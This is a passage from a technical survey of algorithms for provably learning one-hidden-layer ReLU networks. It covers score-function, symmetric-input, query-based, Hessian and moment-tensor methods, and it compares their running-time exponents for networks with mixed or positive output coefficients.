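For Gaussian inputs, the average of σ⁗ is the same for every unit vector, so positive output coefficients are enough to give the κ_i the same sign. For other inputs, the average depends on the direction of w_i. With a ReLU, it equals the second derivative, at zero, of the density of w_i·x. If the inputs are an equal mixture of two unit Gaussians centred at m and −m, this derivative is (s² − 1) exp(−s²/2)/√(2π), where s = w_i·m. It is negative for |s| < 1 and positive for |s| > 1, so a network whose output coefficients are all positive can still have κ_i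 of both signs.

This matters for one of the experiments. Gao and colleagues tested L with an estimated score function on two inputs and two ReLUs, using a mixture centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The teacher's weight vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), so s = 1 for both neurons and both κ_i are exactly zero. With the exact score function, nothing would remain of L except the penalty on the lengths of the student's vectors. Gao and colleagues report that the student found the teacher quickly, but the theorem can't explain this. (Their estimator also used p = 2, while its own theory requires p to be at least 4 here.)

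The larger experiment has a similar problem. It used 50 inputs with independent coordinates, each with density ½exp(−|x|), and 50 ReLUs whose weight vectors were the coordinate axes. Minimising L recovered the teacher from 8,192 examples, while minimising the squared loss or G got stuck. The printed score function is s^⊗4, where s is the vector of the signs of the inputs, which ignores the kink in the density at zero. The first entry of s^⊗4 is always 1, but every entry of a correct fourth-order score function averages to zero, because the fourth derivative of a constant is zero.

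In this test, the average of y times s^⊗4 equals the average label times the average of s^⊗4. This is because the even part of each ReLU depends only on the size of its input coordinate, which is independent of the signs, and the odd part averages to zero. If the simulation used the printed formula, replacing every label with the average label would have given the same population loss, so the student could only have found the axes from the shape of the input distribution. The theorem for smooth densities still holds, but these two experiments don't support it.

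### Symmetric inputs and several outputs

Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, don't need to know the density at all. They assume only that x and −x are equally likely. For a single ReLU, the labels at x and −x differ by w·x, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Averaging over both gives

E[yx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] w,

so the learner can find w by estimating two averages and solving a linear system.

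To extend this to k neurons, they assume that the network has at least k outputs. The label is a vector, y = Aσ(Wx), where the rows of W are the hidden weight vectors and each column of A holds one neuron's output coefficients. Some combinations of the outputs contain only one neuron. For example, if the two outputs are h_1 + h_2 and h_1 − h_2, where h_i is the output of neuron i, adding them leaves 2h_1. Once the learner has such a combination, it can use the single-neuron formula. Finding these combinations is difficult because the learner does not know A.

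The test can be understood by comparing outputs at x and −x. A single ReLU without a bias is zero at one or the other, so the product of its two outputs is always zero. For a combination u·y = Σ c_i σ(w_i·x), the product of the values at x and −x is the sum of c_i c_j |w_i·x||w_j·x| over all pairs of neurons for which w_i·x and w_j·x have opposite signs. The learner can compute this product without a label at −x, because y(−x) = y(x) − AWx, and symmetry gives AW = 2E[yxᵀ]E[xxᵀ]⁻¹.

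If some of the c_i are negative, the average of the product could be zero because its terms cancel. The learner therefore multiplies by the matrix xxᵀ before averaging, which gives Σ c_i c_j M_ij over all pairs. Here M_ij is the average of |w_i·x||w_j·x| xxᵀ over the inputs where w_i·x and w_j·x have opposite signs, with all other inputs contributing zero. If the matrices M_ij are linearly independent, this sum is zero only when every product c_i c_j is zero, so at most one neuron is left.

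Each entry of this matrix is quadratic in u, and solving quadratic equations is NP-hard in general. Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by treating each product of two entries of u as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear. The solutions are exactly the weighted sums of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ, where z_1 to z_k are the combinations that isolate single neurons. The learner takes two random solutions, X and Y, and recovers the z_i as the eigenvectors of XY⁻¹.

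The method requires A, W and E[xxᵀ] to have full rank, and W can have full rank only if k ≤ d. The M_ij must also be linearly independent, and if the labels are noisy, they must be independent of E[xxᵀ] too. Small random perturbations of A, W and the input distribution are enough to ensure these conditions. The main restriction is the number of outputs, because a single-output network, the kind studied in the rest of this subject, can have only one neuron. The method also doesn't allow biases.

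The sample bound is polynomial but very large. For inputs of length about √d and constant values of the other quantities, the bound for finding the span of the z_i z_iᵀ grows like d¹³k³, which is 10¹⁶ for ten input dimensions and ten neurons. In experiments with random perpendicular weights, a few times as many examples as parameters were enough for a 10 × 10 network (200 parameters) and a 32 × 32 one (2,048). These experiments used a more robust method to find the z_i and fitted W by gradient descent.

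Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest making any data set symmetric by adding the negative of every input, which at most doubles the labelling work. But this requires labels for inputs that weren't in the original data, so the learner is already choosing some of its own inputs.

### Walking along a line until a ReLU switches on

A learner with query access can ask for the label of any input. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that such access is enough to learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network in polynomial time, including networks with biases and with both positive and negative output coefficients.

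The geometry is simple. Neuron i switches on or off at the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0, and any line that isn't parallel to this hyperplane crosses it exactly once. So a random line x_0 + tv crosses every neuron's hyperplane, neuron i's at

t_i = −(w_i·x_0 + b_i)/(w_i·v).

Along the line, the network's output is piecewise linear, with kinks at the t_i. If only one neuron has a kink at t_i, the network's gradient changes there by a_i w_i or −a_i w_i, since the other neurons contribute the same gradient on both sides.

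Take the network

f(x) = σ(x_1) − 2σ(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 − 1)

and walk along the x_1 axis. The slope is 0 until x_1 = 0, then 1 until x_1 = 5/3, and −0.2 after that. Just before the second kink the gradient is (1, 0), and just after it the gradient is (−0.2, −1.6). The difference is (−1.2, −1.6), or −2 times (0.6, 0.8), which gives the neuron's direction and the size of its output coefficient. The slope fell at the kink, so the coefficient is negative, and the position of the kink gives the bias. The learner can't tell whether the neuron switched on or off, but the two possibilities differ only by a linear function, which it can fit at the end.

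Measuring a gradient takes d + 1 queries, one at a point and d at small displacements from it. In 100 dimensions, 202 queries are enough to identify a neuron once the learner knows where its kink is. The theorem assumes exact answers, and the small displacements would magnify any error in them.

Finding the kinks is harder than it looks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional network

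σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − δ) − σ(2x − 2a − δ),

which is zero everywhere except for a small triangular bump between a and a + δ. A binary search compares the slopes at the ends and the middle of an interval, finds them all equal to zero, and can't tell which half contains the bump. The learner has to check on the order of 1/δ points. Near the origin the bump's mean square is about δ³/30, so for a target mean squared error of ε the learner can ignore bumps narrower than about (30ε)^(1/3). The number of queries is therefore polynomial in 1/ε, but it can't be logarithmic.

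Their algorithm divides a long stretch of a random line into short equal intervals and measures the gradient at the middle of each. The differences between these gradients, with the matching differences in intercept, give a list of candidate neurons. The main part of the proof deals with kinks that are too close together to separate. On a random line, kinks are likely to be this close only if their neurons have similar hyperplanes, and a group of such neurons behaves almost like one or two ReLUs or a linear function. The algorithm uses the change in gradient across the whole group to find this simpler replacement. It then uses linear regression to find the coefficients of all the candidates.

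The result is a prediction guarantee, with time and queries polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the sizes of the weights and biases. Parameter recovery isn't possible at this level of generality, because nearly identical neurons can be arbitrarily hard to separate.

Choosing the inputs in advance isn't enough for exact identification either. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved that no finite set of inputs distinguishes all ReLU networks with k ≥ 2 neurons, even after excluding networks with redundant neurons. When k = 2, for example, large enough biases make both neurons active at every input in the set, so the labels determine only the sum of two linear functions. For any one network, though, some finite set distinguishes it from all others of the same size. For sigmoids and the hyperbolic tangent, a single finite set works for every network of a given size.

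### Recovering weights from curvature

Smooth activations have no kinks, but their curvature contains similar information. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs. If every output coefficient is 1, the Hessian at x is

Σ σ″(w_i·x + b_i) w_i w_iᵀ.

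One Hessian can't identify the weight vectors, for the same reason that the degree-2 moment can't. But Hessians at different points x combine the same matrices w_i w_iᵀ with different coefficients. With enough Hessians, the learner can recover the span of these k matrices and search it for matrices of rank one.

Suppose the weight vectors are w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), and the Hessian at some point is the identity. This Hessian and a second one with unequal diagonal entries span the space of diagonal matrices, in which the only rank-one matrices are multiples of w_1w_1ᵀ and w_2w_2ᵀ. To find them, Fornasier and colleagues start from random unit vectors u and maximise the squared length of the projection of uuᵀ onto the space. If u is at an angle θ, this squared length is cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, the same function obtained from the fourth-order tensor. They then use derivatives at the origin to find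 the signs and rough biases, and refine the biases by gradient descent.

The matrices w_i w_iᵀ can be linearly independent for far more than d neurons, as in NN-LIFT's version for k > d. Fornasier and colleagues prove recovery for random unit weight vectors and limited biases when k log²k is at most a constant times d², using about dk² log²k queries. They guarantee polynomial time only when k grows no faster than d. For larger k, the search may also find local maxima that aren't weight vectors, and nobody has proved how many starts it needs. The result excludes ReLUs because their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink.

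In experiments with hyperbolic tangents, the Hessian method recovered all the weights and biases in every setting, including 1,000 neurons with 50 inputs, and took less than five minutes per run. SGD on random Gaussian inputs failed on a network of that size, even with 50 minutes of training and several step sizes. The two learners also used different algorithms, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of using queries instead of random examples. The Hessian method did not need less data. It measured about 3,900 Hessians with 1,275 distinct entries each, which takes at least five million queries, while SGD's standard setting used about six million examples.

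### Why random examples make the problem harder

Random examples can also supply derivatives, but only as averages. Fornasier and colleagues note that their learner could estimate the space of Hessians from random inputs using integration by parts, as in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (2018). The number of examples needed then includes a factor that depends on the input distribution and may grow with d.

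A learner with random examples can't measure a gradient directly because its inputs are too far apart. Two standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart, and the probability that they are within 1 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵. So the learner can't hold the other neurons fixed while one switches on. It has to use averages over all the inputs, which combine contributions from every neuron. When the output coefficients have mixed signs, these contributions can largely cancel.

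The clearest evidence that queries help comes from learning a single ReLU when the labels contain arbitrary errors and the goal is to predict almost as well as the best ReLU. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs in time poly(d) · 2^poly(1/ε). It uses queries to estimate gradients of a smoothed version of the labels, finds the few directions in which the smoothed labels vary most, and fits a polynomial in those directions. With random examples alone, the best known algorithm takes time d^poly(1/ε), and under standard cryptographic assumptions no algorithm can do substantially better.

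Diakonikolas and colleagues report that, with exact labels and several neurons, it's still open whether random Gaussian examples are enough to learn ReLU networks with mixed signs and no biases in fully polynomial time. The known lower bounds don't settle this because they either restrict the type of algorithm or add biases and a little label noise. Chen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes exact answers to the learner's queries, shows that these networks aren't inherently hard to identify. If learning them from random examples turns out to be intractable, the cause will be the learner's limited access to the network.

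## Arbitrary weights: searching a low-dimensional subspace

The guarantees so far for random examples assume that the weight vectors are not too close to one another or to linear dependence. Without such an assumption, two neurons can have the same weight vector and cancel completely, so the learner can be guaranteed only to predict well, not to recover the weights.

Even prediction needs some limit on cancellation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

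σ(u·x) + σ(v·x) − σ((u + v)·x),

which is zero unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. If u and v are 1° apart, this happens for one input in 180. At a thousandth of a degree, it happens for one in 180,000. A learner that has seen only zeros can't work out the rest of the function, so no fixed number of examples guarantees an error that is small relative to the function's own size. The theorems for mixed signs therefore assume that the absolute values of the output coefficients add up to at most 1 (or some known R), and they measure the error ε on that scale.

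### A subspace from the second moment

Positive coefficients can't cancel, which makes them easier. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, gave the first algorithm for this case that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k, whatever the weight vectors. Previously, even k = 3 was open. The algorithm uses the matrix

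A = E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ,

which is the degree-2 moment up to a constant. This matrix can't separate the neurons, but here it only has to show which subspace they lie in. The learner estimates A, keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and ignores every other direction.

The resulting subspace V may miss some weight vectors because the estimate is noisy. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most δ in any direction, and let r_i be the part of w_i that lies outside V. A has at most k non-zero eigenvalues, so outside V the estimate is at most δ, and A itself is at most 2δ. But neuron i alone contributes a_i‖r_i‖⁴/√(2π) to r_iᵀAr_i, and the other neurons can only add to this. Comparing the two gives

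a_i‖r_i‖² ≤ 2√(2π) δ ≈ 5δ.

So a neuron can be far from V only if its coefficient is small. If the coefficients add up to 1, projecting every weight vector onto V introduces a mean squared error of at most about 5kδ.

The two neurons 1° apart from the first section are therefore no obstacle, because the first eigenvector still gives a good network even if noise determines the second.

The learner now has to find k vectors in a k-dimensional space. It can treat the length of each vector as that neuron's output coefficient, so k² numbers describe the whole network. With d = 100 and k = 3, that is 9 numbers instead of 300. A grid with a spacing of about ε/k has (k/ε)^O(k) points for one vector, and choosing k vectors from it gives

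((k/ε)^O(k))^k = (k/ε)^O(k²)

candidate networks. The learner tests them all on fresh examples and keeps the best. The algorithm uses only about d · poly(k/ε) examples in total, but its running time is poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²).

For constant ε, this is polynomial in d as long as k is at most about √(log d), which is less than 4 even when d is a million. Later algorithms for positive coefficients are much faster. The theorem also covers other non-negative activations with a bounded slope, but only if their degree-2 coefficient is positive, which excludes the sigmoid.

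### How neurons of opposite sign hide each other

With mixed signs, the other neurons can cancel neuron i's contribution to A. Any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane give the identity matrix, so subtracting one such pair from another leaves zero. For example,

f(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| − |x_1 + x_2|/√2 − |x_1 − x_2|/√2

is a network of eight ReLUs, because |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). All its Hermite moments below degree 4 are zero, although its output has a root mean square of about 0.34. The matrix A is therefore zero, and its eigenvectors say nothing about the plane in which the neurons lie.

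Diakonikolas and colleagues generalise this example. They use k ReLUs, where k is a multiple of 4, with weight vectors spaced evenly around a circle and coefficients alternating between 1 and −1. Every moment below degree k/2 vanishes. With 20 neurons, the first non-zero moment has degree 10, and in 100 dimensions its tensor has about 4 × 10¹³ distinct entries. The same construction gives a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms.

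### Contracting with a random vector

Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, found the first algorithm for mixed signs whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k. They estimate the moments of several even degrees ℓ and contract all but two indices of each tensor with a random vector g. After division by the activation's coefficient, this leaves the matrix

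M_ℓ = Σ a_i (w_i·g)^(ℓ−2) w_i w_iᵀ.

Each degree gives the neurons different weights, so neurons that cancel at one degree needn't cancel at another. In the eight-neuron network, M_2 is zero, but if g is the unit vector e_1 along the first axis, then M_4 = 2e_1e_1ᵀ − I within the plane of the neurons. Its eigenvalues there are 1 and −1, and the corresponding eigenvectors span the plane.

Nearly identical neurons are harder to handle. Merging two neurons at distance γ changes the moments by order γ, but separating them requires moments much more accurate than γ. A simple distance threshold therefore fails. Chen and colleagues instead look for gaps. Neuron i has a gap at γ if every other neuron is either farther than γ from it or closer than about (γ/d)^O(k).

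If each distance between neurons is roughly the k-th power of the one before, a gap that works for all of them may exist only at a distance of d^(−k^Θ(k)). A gap for just one neuron can be found at a distance no smaller than d^(−k^Θ(log k)). The algorithm learns the neurons that have gaps, subtracts them from the labels and repeats. It needs only about log k stages, but errors grow rapidly from one stage to the next, and the total running time is (d/ε)^(k^O(log² k)).

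Chen and Narayanan (2023), in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, showed that one stage is enough. In the proof, they group the neurons into clusters by their values of w_i·g. Suppose a polynomial p equals 1 at (w_i·g)² for every neuron in one cluster and 0 for every other neuron. Then the sum of M_2, M_4, M_6 and so on, weighted by the coefficients of p, is Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ over that cluster alone.

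The difficulty is to keep the coefficients of p small, since they magnify the noise in the estimates. Isolating individual neurons would mean dividing by the differences between nearly equal values. Chen and Narayanan's polynomial divides only by differences between one cluster and the rest. For example, suppose that three neurons have the values 0.20, 0.21 and 0.80. To isolate the first two, take

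p(z) = 1 − (z − 0.20)(z − 0.21) / ((0.80 − 0.20)(0.80 − 0.21)).

All its coefficients are below 3, and they stay below 3 even if 0.21 moves all the way to 0.20.

The algorithm combines the significant eigenvectors of M_2, M_4, …, M_(2k²+2) into a subspace of dimension at most k, then searches a grid of weight vectors and output coefficients. It never computes p or the clusters. If the sum of a cluster's coefficients isn't negligible, the subspace contains a vector close to the cluster. If the coefficients nearly cancel, the cluster hardly affects the output and the learner can leave it out.

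This takes (dk/ε)^O(k²) time and examples when R is constant. The degree of p is the number of neurons in the cluster times the number outside it. This product can grow like k², so the method may need moments of order k². If the neurons are well separated, as in the alternating network, each cluster has one member and moments of order about 2k are enough. The grid search also takes time exponential in k² in general, though it uses few extra examples.

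### Why the first 4k moments are enough

Diakonikolas and Kane reduced the exponent to order k for all networks. They estimate the moments T_1 to T_4k and define

Q(v) = Σ ‖T_m v‖², with m running from 1 to 4k,

where T_m v is the result of contracting one index of T_m with v. Because Q adds up squares, a positive contribution at one degree can't cancel a negative one at another. The learner again takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as its subspace V.

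This V needn't be close to every weight vector. By construction, contracting any of the first 4k moments with a direction perpendicular to V gives almost zero. But the network's output also depends on higher moments, which might still be large in such a direction.

They can't be, because a sum of powers of a few numbers can't start very small and become large much later. With two numbers z_1 and z_2 between −1 and 1, let s_t = a_1z_1^t + a_2z_2^t. Then

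s_3 = (z_1² + z_1z_2 + z_2²) s_1 − z_1z_2(z_1 + z_2) s_0,

so |s_3| is at most 3|s_1| + 2|s_0|. The first multiplier is (z_1³ − z_2³)/(z_1 − z_2), which looks dangerous when z_1 and z_2 are nearly equal. But the division comes out exactly and leaves a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. Such polynomials are called Schur polynomials, and they are largest here when every z_i is 1. For k numbers and t ≥ k, Diakonikolas and Kane show that |s_t| is at most (2k)^k times the binomial coefficient "t choose k − 1" times the largest of |s_0| to |s_(k−1)|.

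The same bound holds for tensors. In the application, the tensors measure the difference between the teacher's moments and their projections onto V. Because these tensors involve 2k vectors (the k weight vectors and their projections) and only even degrees matter beyond degree 1, the algorithm uses moments up to order 4k.

In the last step, the learner fits a polynomial of degree about ε^(−4/3) in the k coordinates of V, instead of searching a grid for a network inside V. The polynomial has only (1/ε)^O(k) coefficients, so the total running time is (dk/ε)^O(k). The learner outputs this polynomial rather than a network. Diakonikolas and Kane expect that producing a sum of slightly smoothed ReLUs would raise the running time to (dk/ε)^O(k²).

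### What the exponents mean for three neurons and for twenty

The table sets the unspecified constants in the exponents to 1 and uses logarithms to base 2. For positive coefficients, the exponent applies to k/ε, not to d.

| Algorithm | Signs | Running time | Exponent, k = 3 | Exponent, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | Positive | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) | 9 | 400 |
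| Chen and colleagues | Mixed | (d/ε)^(k^O(log² k)) | 16 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chen and Narayanan | Mixed | (dk/ε)^O(k²) | 9 | 400 |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Mixed | (dk/ε)^O(k) | 3 | 20 |

All four algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial depends on k. With the best exponent for mixed signs, doubling the input dimension d multiplies the bound by 8 for three neurons and by about a million for twenty. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, (dk/ε)^k is about 3 × 10¹⁰ with three neurons. With twenty neurons, which is still a very narrow network, it is about 10⁸⁶.

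The true constants make Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm impractical as written, even for k = 3. With three neurons, it uses moments up to order 12, and in 100 dimensions the order-12 tensor alone has about 4 × 10¹⁵ distinct entries.

### Has anyone improved the exponent?

No one seems to have improved the exponent for mixed signs. In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still gave (dk/ε)^O(k) as the latest bound. Their fully polynomial algorithm, like Zheng's, requires positive coefficients.

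An algorithm can avoid the large power of d by making a trade-off elsewhere. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that depend on the input only through K hidden directions. Its algorithm looks at the moments of the inputs whose labels fall in a narrow range. In the eight-neuron network, a label can be far from zero only if x has a large component in the plane of the neurons. Among examples with such labels, the average of xxᵀ is therefore larger in the plane than outside it, so a second-order moment is enough to find the plane.

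For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, this takes d² · 2^O(K³L²/ε²) examples, where L limits how fast the output can change and ε is now the mean squared error. The power of d no longer depends on the number of neurons. But with K = 3, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent of 2 is 2,700, up to a constant factor.

Other recent work on such functions, known as multi-index models, mostly concerns how the number of examples and the running time depend on d when the number of hidden directions is fixed. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) find the hidden subspace of a ReLU network from a number of examples proportional to d. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026) extend this kind of analysis to all spherically symmetric inputs, and give evidence that sometimes no single algorithm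 can minimise both the number of examples and the running time. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) reduce the exponent of d from exponential to polynomial in k for yes-or-no functions of k linear thresholds, but their theorems don't cover real-valued networks.

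## Positive output coefficients: a fully polynomial algorithm

If all the output coefficients are positive, the network's output can't be small unless the coefficients are. When they sum to b, the average label under Gaussian inputs is b/√(2π), or about 0.4b, and the root mean square is at most 0.71b. A learner can therefore estimate the network's scale by averaging a few labels and aim for an error that is small relative to the function itself, which no learner can guarantee when the signs are mixed. Two algorithms from October 2026, one by Diakonikolas and colleagues and the other by Zheng, reach such an error in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. The two papers appeared within days of each other and use similar methods.

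### Fewer candidates than a grid

The subspace search of 2020 takes time exponential in k² because it tries every network on a grid. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models*, replaced the grid with a much smaller set of candidates. For a polynomial q whose terms all have degree m, the sum Σ a_i q(w_i)² depends only on the degree-2m moment, so the learner can estimate it. If the sum is zero, then q(w_i) = 0 for every neuron, because positive multiples of squares can't cancel. For each m, these are only k linear conditions on q, so many polynomials satisfy them, and the weight vectors must lie where all these polynomials vanish.

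For m = 1 the polynomials are linear functions, and the set where they vanish is the subspace that the weight vectors span. Higher-degree polynomials narrow this set further. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that about (k/ε)^O(k^(1/m)) points are enough to come within ε of every point where the polynomials nearly vanish, with a constant in the exponent that depends on m. If m grows like log k, then k^(1/m) stays bounded, and the total running time is poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k). For 20 neurons, with constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2 as before, the exponent falls from 400 to about 19, but it still grows with k, so the bound is only quasi-polynomial.

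### Working with tensors too large to store

Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε. It approximates the network by its Hermite expansion up to some degree n, which requires high-degree moment tensors. In 100 dimensions, a moment tensor of degree 40 has 10⁸⁰ entries, so the algorithm keeps only a compressed description of each tensor.

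Zheng gives a version of the compression that is easy to follow. Arrange the degree-2j moment as a matrix,

M_j = Σ a_i w_i^⊗j (w_i^⊗j)ᵀ.

The matrix M_j has d^j rows, but its rank is at most k, and with positive coefficients it has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose the learner already has k tensors of order j − 1 whose linear combinations include every w_i^⊗(j−1). Multiplying each of them by each of the d coordinate vectors gives kd tensors of order j, whose linear combinations include every w_i^⊗j. The learner estimates M_j only within the span of these kd tensors, as a kd × kd matrix, and keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the starting point for the next order. With d = 100 and k = 10, this smaller matrix is never larger than 1,000 × 1,000. The stored tensors form a chain of small matrices called a tensor train.

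Each entry of the small matrix is an average of the label times a Hermite polynomial in d variables, which the learner can't write out either. Instead, it uses the fact that He_m(x) is the average of (x + √−1 z)^m over a standard Gaussian z. For m = 2, this average is x² − 1. The learner draws a random vector z for each example and passes x + √−1 z through the chain. This extra randomness can multiply the variance of the estimate by 2^(2j), so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the degree.

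For the 2024 algorithm this is expensive, because the kink in the ReLU makes its Hermite coefficients shrink slowly. If the output coefficients add up to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 takes an expansion up to degree 8, but an error of 0.01 takes degree 140 or so, and 2^140 is about 10⁴². In general the degree grows like ε^(−4/3), which gives the bound poly(d, k) · 2^poly(1/ε). (For a cosine activation of fixed frequency the coefficients shrink much faster, and the same algorithm is polynomial in 1/ε as well.)

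The 2026 algorithms also compress high-degree moments, but they use them only to find rough directions. This requires only a degree of order log(k/ε), so a running time exponential in the degree is polynomial in k/ε.

### Making one group of neurons dominate

Diakonikolas and colleagues begin by removing the linear part of the network. The average of y times x is g = ½ Σ a_i w_i, and

y − g·x = ½ Σ a_i |w_i·x|.

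The right-hand side doesn't change if any w_i becomes −w_i, so the learner only has to find the weight vectors up to sign. It can also ignore neurons with very small coefficients. If ε is the target mean squared error, removing k neurons with coefficients below √ε/(4k) changes the output by less than √ε/4 in root mean square.

To find the directions, the learner contracts the moment of degree 2p + 2 with a random vector u, called a probe, as the mixed-sign algorithms of the last section do. This gives the matrix

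M(u) = Σ a_i |w_i·u|^(2p) w_i w_iᵀ.

Those algorithms use such matrices to find a subspace, whereas this one aims to make p so large that a single term dominates. Suppose two neurons have equal coefficients and weight vectors 60° apart, and their correlations with the probe are 0.6 and 0.3.

| p | 0.6^(2p) | 0.3^(2p) | Ratio | Angle between top eigenvector and w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30° |
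| 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4 | 6.9° |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.00073 | 64 | 0.39° |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0000059 | 1,024 | 0.024° |

With p = 0, the top eigenvector is halfway between the two neurons, and by p = 5 it is almost exactly w_1. Even if the second neuron's coefficient were 100 times larger, the error at p = 5 would be only 2.5°.

Other neurons very close to w_1 have nearly the same correlation with u, so the high power doesn't suppress them. But their terms point in almost the same direction as w_1w_1ᵀ, so they do no harm. The method therefore finds one cluster of neurons at a time and doesn't need the neurons to be separated.

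This works only if the probe favours the right neuron. If u has independent Gaussian entries, w_1·u exceeds a large multiple of √(log k) with a probability that is only polynomially small in k. When it does, every other w_i·u equals (w_1·w_i)(w_1·u) plus noise independent of w_1·u. The largest noise among k neurons is typically about √(2 log k), which is too small to close the gap for a neuron that points in a clearly different direction. After polynomially many probes, the learner has a list of eigenvectors that contains, for every neuron with a non-negligible coefficient, a vector within about 8° of it up to sign. The list also contains many useless vectors, which the learner can't yet identify.

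### Why complex probes need fewer examples

Real probes work in principle, but sampling error is a problem because the signal is small. A random unit vector in k dimensions typically has a correlation of about 1/√k with each neuron, so M(u) has size k^(−p). With k = 100 and p = 10, this is 10⁻²⁰, and detecting it takes about 10⁴⁰ examples. Making u longer doesn't help, since it magnifies the signal and the noise equally. Because p must grow like log(k/ε), the number of examples is quasi-polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues present this version as a warm-up.

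The polynomial version contracts the compressed moments with a complex probe u = g + √−1 h, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors. Sampling error can tilt the k-dimensional space in the compressed description towards tensors unrelated to the neurons. If u^⊗p is large along one of these tensors, the error in M(u) is also large.

Real and complex Gaussian probes differ at order 2. For a real probe u, the component of u^⊗2 along a neuron's tensor w^⊗2 is (w·u)², which has mean square 3. The component along the unit-length identity matrix is ‖u‖²/√d, which has mean square d + 2, or 102 in 100 dimensions. So an irrelevant direction can receive over 30 times as much weight as a neuron. For a complex probe u = g + √−1 h, u·u is (‖g‖² − ‖h‖²) + 2√−1 g·h. Its real and imaginary parts average to zero, and the mean square is 8 along both the neuron's tensor and the identity.

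At order p, a complex probe has mean square 2^p p! along every symmetric tensor of unit length, while a real probe's mean square can reach roughly d^(p/2) in the worst direction. The algorithm divides the tensor by √(p!), which leaves a noise factor of 2^p, and this is polynomial in k/ε because p is logarithmic. The signal also remains usable after the division, since |w_1·u|^(2p) exceeds p! with a probability that falls only exponentially in p.

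### Magnifying the remaining error

To bring the error down to ε in polynomial time, Diakonikolas and colleagues run the rough method again on a modified problem in which the remaining error is large. A stronger requirement on the eigenvectors would take more than polynomial time to reach that error, because it would need a much higher degree.

Suppose v is a candidate close to w_1. The learner accepts each example with probability

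exp(−(γ⁻² − 1)(v·x)²/2),

which keeps mostly inputs that are nearly perpendicular to v. The learner accepts a fraction γ of the examples overall. Along v the accepted inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation γ, and in the other directions they are unchanged. Stretching them by 1/γ along v makes them standard Gaussian again.

In the new coordinates, the labels still come from a positive ReLU network with k neurons, but the part of each weight vector along v has shrunk by a factor of γ. If v was 5° from w_1 and γ = 0.01, the new w_1 is about 83° from v and points almost exactly in the direction v has to move. This requires drawing 100 examples for every one accepted.

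The rough method can now find this direction with a correlation of at least 0.9. If v was within an angle r of w_1, turning it by 4r/5 in that direction leaves it within 3r/5. The correct direction on the new list and its sign are unknown, so the algorithm tries every direction with both signs and keeps every result. Three such steps reduce the error to at most 0.216r for at least one vector on the list.

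### Testing and pruning

Each of these steps multiplies the number of candidates by a polynomial factor. Repeating this over about log(k/ε) rounds would make the list too long, so the learner has to cut it back after every round.

The algorithm first tests each candidate v by estimating Σ a_i |v·w_i|^q for a large even number q. This sum is the degree-q Hermite moment in direction v divided by the activation's degree-q Hermite coefficient, so estimating it involves no tensors. If v is within angle r of a neuron with coefficient at least a_0, the sum is at least a_0 cos^q r. If v is farther than (1 + τ)r from every neuron, the sum is at most k cos^q((1 + τ)r), which is far smaller when q is large enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues use τ = 1/200, so at r = 0.1 the test must distinguish an angle of 0.1 radians from one of 0.1005. With ten neurons and ε = 0.01, this takes a Hermite polynomial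 of degree about 330,000.

The vectors that pass are all close to some neuron, but many may be close to the same one. The learner goes through them in order and keeps a vector only if it is more than 2.02r from all those already kept. Two vectors near the same neuron are closer together than that, so the learner keeps at most k. It may discard the best candidate for a neuron, but only if it has already kept another vector within 3.02r of that neuron.

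Allowing for this loss, each round multiplies the error bound by 3.02 × 0.216, or about 0.65. With ten neurons and ε = 0.01, the proof needs 15 rounds.

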